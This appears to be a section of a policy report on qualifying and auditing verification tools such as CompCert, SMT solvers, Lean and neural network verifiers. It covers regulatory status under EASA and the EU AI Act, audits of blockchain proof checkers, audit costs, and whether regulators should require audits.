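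In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues reported that they had tested C compilers with random programs and found bugs in every one. In CompCert, the errors came from unproved code and from an incomplete description of the processor. After CompCert's developers fixed these, the testers found no more cases of wrong code. AbsInt, which sells the commercial version of CompCert, now quotes their remark about its "apparent unbreakability" in *Formally verified compilation*.

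Bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé later collected fit the same pattern. After the proved passes, unproved code expands some instructions into several others and prints the result as text. One bug printed the numbers in certain multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. In another, a faulty test for whether two registers were the same produced wrong machine code for copying memory on four processor families, without any warning.

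A more worrying group of bugs were in the formal description that the proof relies on, which left out registers that some instructions overwrite. CompCert apparently never produced wrong code as a result, because it stored nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them and proved it correct, and the compiled programs would still have failed.

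MTU, a German engine maker, found a way to qualify CompCert despite such gaps. It makes diesel engines for the emergency generators that supply a nuclear plant's control and cooling systems when the electrical grid fails. In 2017 it qualified CompCert for the software that controls these engines, under IEC 61508 and the nuclear standard IEC 60880. Kästner and colleagues, who include MTU and AbsInt staff as well as CompCert's creators, describe how MTU used different evidence for different parts of the process:

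- For the preprocessor, which prepares the source files, MTU used a well-established version of the open-source compiler GCC and ran a suite of tests on it. Strict coding rules limited the features it had to test.
- For the main translation, it relied on CompCert's proof, together with a public test suite for the parts of parsing that the proof leaves out.
- For assembling and linking, it used Valex, a program that compares the finished machine code with the assembly code inside CompCert.
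- To rule out undefined behaviour, it used the static analyser Astrée.

MTU also had to qualify Valex and Astrée. Valex should catch an instruction that CompCert prints incorrectly, but it might miss an error like the one in the memory-copying routine, which arises before CompCert prints the instructions. Tests on a simulator and on a real engine were the final check.

The effort also made the software faster. MTU didn't trust the old compiler's optimisations, so it had switched them all off. CompCert's proved optimisations cut the estimated worst-case processor load by 28% and the program's stack memory by about 40%. These savings gave MTU a commercial reason to want a proof. Customers of neural network verifiers don't yet give the tools' makers a commercial reason to provide one.

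Aviation took longer to accept CompCert. Aircraft developers can often avoid qualifying a compiler by testing the compiled program, but those tests are expensive. In early 2026, 18 years after its first public release, CompCert became the first compiler to earn certification credit for critical aircraft software under DO-178C, DO-330 and DO-333. The credit was for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72 passenger planes. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that proofs about source code can now replace some tests of the compiled program. According to CompCert's website, the qualification was "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus.

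### Neural networks: no accepted case yet

No regulator appears to have accepted a neural network verifier's result as certification evidence. The closest examples are research. Cofer (2023) presented work that used Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The EU aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning. They intended their report to point out opportunities, and it recommends no particular tools.

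EASA is still writing its rules on AI. It published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and proposed a third on 3 June 2026. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that run with little or no human involvement, and it was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Concept papers are guidance, and the binding rules will come from a separate process, which began on 10 November 2025 with a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

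Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA has set objectives for developers of AI systems, but there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods they should use to meet them. A developer who wants to show that a network is robust therefore doesn't know in advance whether EASA would accept a result from α,β-CROWN, or what evidence about the tool it would want.

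In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) applied the usual principle to tools that contain AI. Such a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A company that relies on the output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The principle would cover a language model that reviews test results, for example. It would be strange to hold a conventional verifier that analyses a neural network to a lower standard just because the verifier contains no AI.

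The US FAA, in its AI roadmap, favours working within existing aviation safety requirements. Under that approach, a neural network verifier would naturally be qualified under DO-330. An international committee has also been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation. Jahn (2025) outlined its structure in *ARP 6983 / ED-324*.

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is the international standard closest to what these verifiers do, but it is voluntary. A draft ISO/IEC specification on testing AI systems (2025) refers to the same series of standards. Neither document requires a regulator to accept a verifier's result.

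### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and robust. It doesn't require a mathematical proof, and it has no equivalent of tool qualification.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards before the duties begin.

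Those standards will matter more to tool developers than the Act itself. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described the standards as still to come. They could include rules for the tools that measure robustness, which would be easier to add now than after companies have built their compliance work around unqualified tools.

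The one phrase in the Act relevant to AI evaluation tools requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But a tool can be both standard and faulty, as SWE-bench Verified was. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, evaluations should also be internally valid and reproducible. A grader that rewards an empty response would not meet those criteria, but the fault would be found only if somebody looked for it. Neither the Act nor the code requires evidence that the scoring software is correct.

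For aircraft, cars and industrial equipment, it is well established that a tool needs qualification if people rely on its output without verifying it. The AI Act hasn't adopted this principle. EASA has endorsed it for AI-based tools but hasn't yet explained what it would mean for a neural network verifier.

### Why open-source tools have a harder time

A company that wants to qualify an open-source verifier faces three difficulties. One is that development records are often missing. AbsInt's *Qualification Software Life Cycle Data* reports describe how the company develops its tools, and customers can give them to an aviation regulator. A university group that has built a verifier over ten years, partly through doctoral projects, seldom has similar records, and nobody can write a convincing development plan after the tool is built. However, the group's code, tests and bug reports are public,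 and many commercial suppliers reveal none of these.

The missing records matter less at TQL-5, which doesn't require development plans. A company could write its own requirements for an open-source verifier, test the verifier against them and submit the results. The records become a serious obstacle when the company wants to use proofs to drop other tests on level A or B software, where proofs would save the most money.

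Frequent releases are another difficulty, and Z3 has many more than CompCert. A company can qualify one version of Z3 and stay with it, but it has to follow every soundness bug that others report and check whether its version is affected. Users of commercial tools face the same burden. When the supplier of MTU's old compiler stopped supporting a version, MTU could either pay the supplier to check whether newly found bugs affected that version or pay to qualify a newer one. BUGSENG's *Continuous Qualification* (2026) criticises companies that qualify a compiler once and then file the document away. The criticism is fair, although BUGSENG sells services in this field.

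Finally, an open-source project usually has no supplier that a customer can hold responsible. Z3's licence, like most open-source licences, excludes any warranty. The aircraft maker is responsible to the regulator in any case, but it normally has a contract with a supplier who must answer questions and fix faults. A company can take on this role for an open-source tool. AbsInt has done so since 2014 for CompCert, whose source code is public. The Rust compiler is open source, and in 2023 the German assessor TÜV SÜD certified a version of it for the most safety-critical car software. AdaCore (2023), which helped with that work, counted it as its 17th successful qualification of a set of development tools. No company offers anything comparable for α,β-CROWN or Marabou, probably because no regulator has yet given customers a reason to pay for it.

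The AI Act requires firms that supply tools or components for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing what information and technical help they will provide. As adopted in 2024, it exempts those who publish such tools under a free and open-source licence. The exemption is sensible because the duty could drive volunteers away, but it means that a company relying on an open-source verifier or evaluation tool must collect evidence about it without guaranteed help from the people who know it best.

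## Independent audits: what they find and whether regulators should require them

Companies that run blockchains routinely pay for independent audits, because a faulty checker can quickly lose them a lot of money. Audits of SMT solvers and neural network verifiers are almost unknown, and no regulator appears to require them.

### What an auditor can examine

The auditor and the client first agree on a scope. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) lists the files its consultants read, the exact versions, and the assumed attacker, who controls a proof and may submit any bytes that make the verifier accept it. (OpenVM is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that it did so correctly.) An audit of an SMT solver would need a similar scope, for instance that the solver must never return a wrong "unsat" for the formulas a particular program verifier generates.

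An audit can also check code against its documented assumptions. zkSecurity's *Audit of the Stwo-Cairo Verifier* compared a proof verifier with the white paper that describes it and found a few differences. It reported even the harmless ones, because the paper's security argument may not apply where the code differs from the paper. The same comparison could benefit neural network verifiers, whose documentation should state whether they assume exact arithmetic and which layer settings they support. Auditors can ask who could tamper with a release before users download it, whether outsiders can report a dangerous bug privately, and who would take over if the main developer left.

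Some audits deal mostly with tests. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranges audits of open-source software, and OSTIF (2026) describes nine that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for. One covered the fuzzing of LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang. The auditors got LLVM's automatic fuzzing working again, extended it from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines of code, and fixed 11 security issues, 8 of which were memory errors. But a compiler without memory errors can still mistranslate a program, and a solver that never crashes can still return a wrong "unsat". An ordinary security audit would probably miss most of these soundness bugs unless the client asked the auditors to look for them.

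An auditor can question code that fuzzing inputs and competition benchmarks never reach. The auto_LiRPA bug, for example, was in code that treated stride and kernel size as equal, and an auditor who asked what happens when they differ could have found it without building a test network. But auditors get tired and overlook things, and an audit report doesn't measure how much they missed.

### The Lean string function

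The security firm Trail of Bits found the bug behind the tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem while trying out a new way to review code with GPT-5.6, not while auditing Lean for a client.

As Ilunga explains, the bug is in a function that cuts a piece out of a string. Lean has a logical definition of this function and a compiled version that runs faster. If a program asks for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. An author could prove that the piece was empty, then run the compiled code to "prove" that the same piece contained the text "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction.

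The second step uses `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The kernel never did the faulty calculation, and it is meant to accept axioms, so this was not a kernel bug. Anyone who runs `#print axioms` on the theorem will see the added axiom listed with three of Lean's standard ones, and can reject the proof.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later. The kernel doesn't compare a definition with the compiled code that replaces it, so outside reviewers can help catch such mismatches. But the discovery isn't evidence that the rest of Lean is sound, because Trail of Bits didn't set out to review all of it.

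### Where money depends on the checker

Kona is a program used to settle disputes on blockchains built with Optimism's software. These blockchains process transactions outside Ethereum, the main blockchain, and report the results to it. Anyone can challenge a result. The two sides then narrow their dispute to a small part of the computation, and a program such as Kona determines which side is right. If the program gives the wrong answer, an attacker can win with a false result.

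Haxatron and Hasan (2026) reviewed Kona for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase over three weeks in early 2026. Their report, *Coinbase*, lists 55 issues, of which two were critical and one was high-risk. One of the critical issues was in a shortcut for cases where the computation has already reached the last block of the claim, so the result stays the same. Kona took this shortcut whenever the starting result and the claimed result were equal, without checking the block number. For example, if the true results after blocks 1, 2 and 3 are A, B and C, an attacker could claim that the result after block 3 is B. The honest side then has to show that block 3 doesn't lead from B to B, but Kona accepted that step. A fuzzer that filled in both results at random would almost never have made them equal.

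The other two serious issues were that Kona could accept an empty result and that it unpacked compressed data differently from the specification. According to Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026), no funds were at risk on Optimism's chains, because Kona was only a fallback there. The auditors had the findings by 27 January and confirmed the fixes on 19 February. The fixes became public on 26 March, after the last operator had upgraded. In July, by contrast, the Collatz exploit for Lean was public before there was a fix.

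Coinbase fixed the three most serious issues and only acknowledged the other 52, including two of medium risk. Someone who knows only that Kona was audited wouldn't know this. Besides using audits, Optimism monitors disputes and can block suspicious ones, because it assumes that its proof system has bugs.

Miden, another zero-knowledge virtual machine, needed much more preparation because its core library is written in an assembly language that had almost no developer tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build these tools, including a program that turns the assembly code into something more readable and a Lean model of the machine. The tools exposed an input that the library accepted from the prover without checking, which a dishonest prover could have used to forge signatures and steal funds. The agents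 also used Lean to produce 95 machine-checked proofs about the library. If the Lean model matches the machine, these proofs are an improvement on most audits, which can report only that nobody found a mistake.

AI also found a critical flaw in OpenVM. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, first tried general-purpose models, which labelled several findings critical or high-risk, but none was exploitable. They then ran zkao, their firm's AI auditor, for more than nine and a half hours. One of its many findings was a bug in a library that programs on OpenVM can use to check signatures and proofs. To save work, the library lets the prover supply a number and checks an equation that contains it. The number must come from a restricted set, but the library didn't check this properly. A dishonest prover could choose a number that made a false equation pass, and so get a forged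 signature accepted. The proving system itself was not affected.

OpenVM had already been through paid reviews. Cantina's *OpenVM v1.2.1-rc.0* lists five medium-risk findings, and Cantina's *OpenVM v1.5.0* lists one low-risk and five informational ones. Version 1.6.0 fixed the critical flaw. The library may have been outside the scope of Cantina's reviews, so anyone relying on a clean audit report should check whether it covers the parts they use.

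### No published audit of a solver

Searches found no published, commissioned audit of an SMT solver or a neural network verifier, though unpublished ones may exist. In October 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed no audit, threat model or security policy for Z3. The closest equivalents are NASA's trial qualification of the model checker Kind 2 and OpenAI's search of Lean's kernel. Audits are more common in cloud computing. OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026) says that 48% of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's projects have been audited, with 131 critical and high-severity issues fixed.

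One reason may be that no single user would gain enough from an audit to pay for one. cvc5's *Third Party Applications* lists several products that use the solver or its predecessor, including Certora's checks for blockchain programs and Atelier B, an industrial development tool. Their makers would all benefit from an audit of cvc5, but each can wait for another to pay.

### What an audit would cost

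Prices are seldom public. Trail of Bits quoted $700 an hour in a 2024 application to the organisation that governs the Arbitrum blockchain, which comes to $28,000 for a 40-hour week. Trail of Bits' *snarkVM* (2022) gives the effort for a review of another zero-knowledge system as 12 weeks, which produced 29 findings, none above medium risk. Applying the same rate to other firms' work gives a rough idea of what such reviews cost:

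| Review | Effort | Cost at $28,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Kona | About 6 weeks, if both researchers worked full time | $168,000 |
| snarkVM | 12 weeks | $336,000 |
| OpenVM 2.0 | 20 weeks over four phases | $560,000 |

OSTIF pays less, an average of about $74,000 per audit according to *Improving Security Posture of Critical Open Source Projects* (Montazery, 2024). The nine audits for the Sovereign Tech Agency cost $642,000, or about $71,000 each.

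A full audit of Z3 or cvc5 would cost far more. Even if a reviewer covered 10,000 lines a week, which is optimistic for code this mathematical, half a million lines would take 50 weeks and cost $1.4 million, nearly as much as the NSF grant for cvc5's upkeep. Reviewing one part, such as integer arithmetic and its proof output, would be more realistic. That would take 12 to 20 weeks and cost between $336,000 and $560,000. Auditing a proof checker with a few thousand lines might fit within OSTIF's average.

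AI reviewers greatly reduce the work of finding possible bugs, but people still have to decide which findings are real. Chaliasos and Pham didn't have time to examine all of zkao's findings in depth, and the critical one stood out partly because zkao had produced a small working exploit. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists "slop reports" among the security trends for 2026. An AI reviewer for a solver should therefore have to supply a formula that the solver answers incorrectly, which a developer can confirm in minutes. AI can also reread the code after every change, which makes it more useful than a one-time human audit for tools that change often.

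### Should regulators insist on an audit?

Supporters of compulsory audits can argue that a company that chooses a faulty verifier accepts some risk for itself, but also puts its aircraft's passengers at risk, and they can't inspect the tool. One soundness bug in a popular solver can also affect many products at once. Blockchain companies pay for outside reviews to protect money, and Kona's flaws came to light while it was still only a fallback, so supporters can argue that tools that protect lives should meet at least the same standard.

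Opponents can reply that a clean audit is weak evidence, as OpenVM shows. A fee of several hundred thousand dollars would also exclude most university groups. Regulators might then have to rely on commercial tools whose code outsiders cannot read, which would reduce public scrutiny.

Others would rather check each answer than the program that produced it. Barbosa (2023), in *Challenges in SMT Proof Production and Checking for Arithmetic Reasoning*, points out that verifying or qualifying a solver is expensive and tends to "freeze" it, because the work must be repeated after every change. If the solver supplies a certificate with each answer, auditors can concentrate on the much smaller program that checks the certificates.

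But good certificates don't exist for everything. Barbosa reports that one rule about the sign of a product, such as that x × y is negative if x is positive and y is negative, took 250 lines of Lean to prove and apply. For one method of solving polynomial equations and inequalities, checking cvc5's proofs was no simpler than solving the problem again. Certificates also don't catch a faulty translation of the problem.

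A third group favours continuous public testing, because audits go out of date quickly and a fuzzing service like CAST can test every change. Haxatron and Hasan warn that any change to the code requires a new review. In October 2025, Veridise (2025) reviewed Kailua, a program for settling blockchain disputes, for the fourth time, because a new version could pause and resume part of its work. Even at OSTIF's average price, auditing each of the 13 releases of Z3's Python package between January and 11 November 2026 would have cost $962,000.

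This argument works against one-time audits of the whole program, but is much weaker against reviews of changes. After its main audit of OpenVM 2.0, zkSecurity reviewed several later changes and checked that moving the code to a newer base hadn't invalidated its earlier work. Testing can miss bugs too, as CVC4's long-lived string bug showed, and audits can improve the tests, as LLVM's did.

Finally, regulators could leave the work to users, who know which features they need. An auditor might spend weeks on Z3's string solver, which wouldn't help a company that uses only integers. Regulators can still set conditions without auditing the tool, as the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, does. Its *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021) covers security evaluations that include proofs in Coq, now called Rocq. Evaluators must confirm that no known critical bug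 in that version affects the proof, and recheck the compiled files with a separate program, coqchk. They must also review code from outside plugins, which could make the kernel accept an invalid proof. Developers must show that their assumptions don't contradict each other, because contradictory assumptions would make the theorems vacuous.

These rules are sensible and take little effort, but they don't protect anyone from undiscovered bugs, such as those in Rocq's kernel that went unnoticed until 2026. Users who test separately also repeat each other's work and may keep their results private. Few users have the necessary skills. TBTL found and fixed cvc5's finite-field bug, but it develops a verifier itself, so it isn't a typical user. It says the work required knowledge of algebra, solver internals, and how to trace a wrong answer back through a long chain of decisions.

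### What the disagreement depends on

Certificates can replace an audit for some tools but not others. They already work well for SAT solvers and many SMT problems, but not for the largest neural networks, and AI evaluation tools have no equivalent. Tools also change at different speeds, so an audit of a stable checker may stay useful for years, while an audit of Z3's string code could be out of date within weeks.

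Liability is harder to settle, because auditors accept little of it. Least Authority's *Derivation Pipeline Changes* (August 2026), a report on changes to Kona and related software, says that it "makes no statements or warranties and is for discussion purposes only". A compulsory audit would therefore not give an injured passenger anyone new to sue. The company that sells the product would remain responsible, which is a good reason for it to pay for the audit. Ideally it would pay into a shared fund, so that several users of cvc5 don't each buy the same audit. A fund would also make auditors less dependent on pleasing one client.

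A shortage of qualified auditors may be the biggest limit on audits. Trail of Bits needed six months to prepare for Miden, even with AI agents, and many of the people who understand neural network verifiers best are building competing ones. If a regulator required audits next year, much of the work would probably go to firms that are good at finding memory errors but have never looked for a wrong "unsat".

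Requiring a full audit of every verification tool would waste a lot of money. Regulators should first identify what they are relying on. If each "verified" result comes with a certificate, they can reasonably require an audit of the certificate checker and the code that translates the user's problem, but not of the solver. Without certificates, a company that uses the tool should have outsiders review the features it uses, in the version it uses, and review any later changes before it upgrades. Evaluation tools used for safety decisions are the best candidates for a compulsory audit, because their scores can't come with a proof, the public can't test them when the test problems are private, and their scoring code is usually much shorter than a solver's code.
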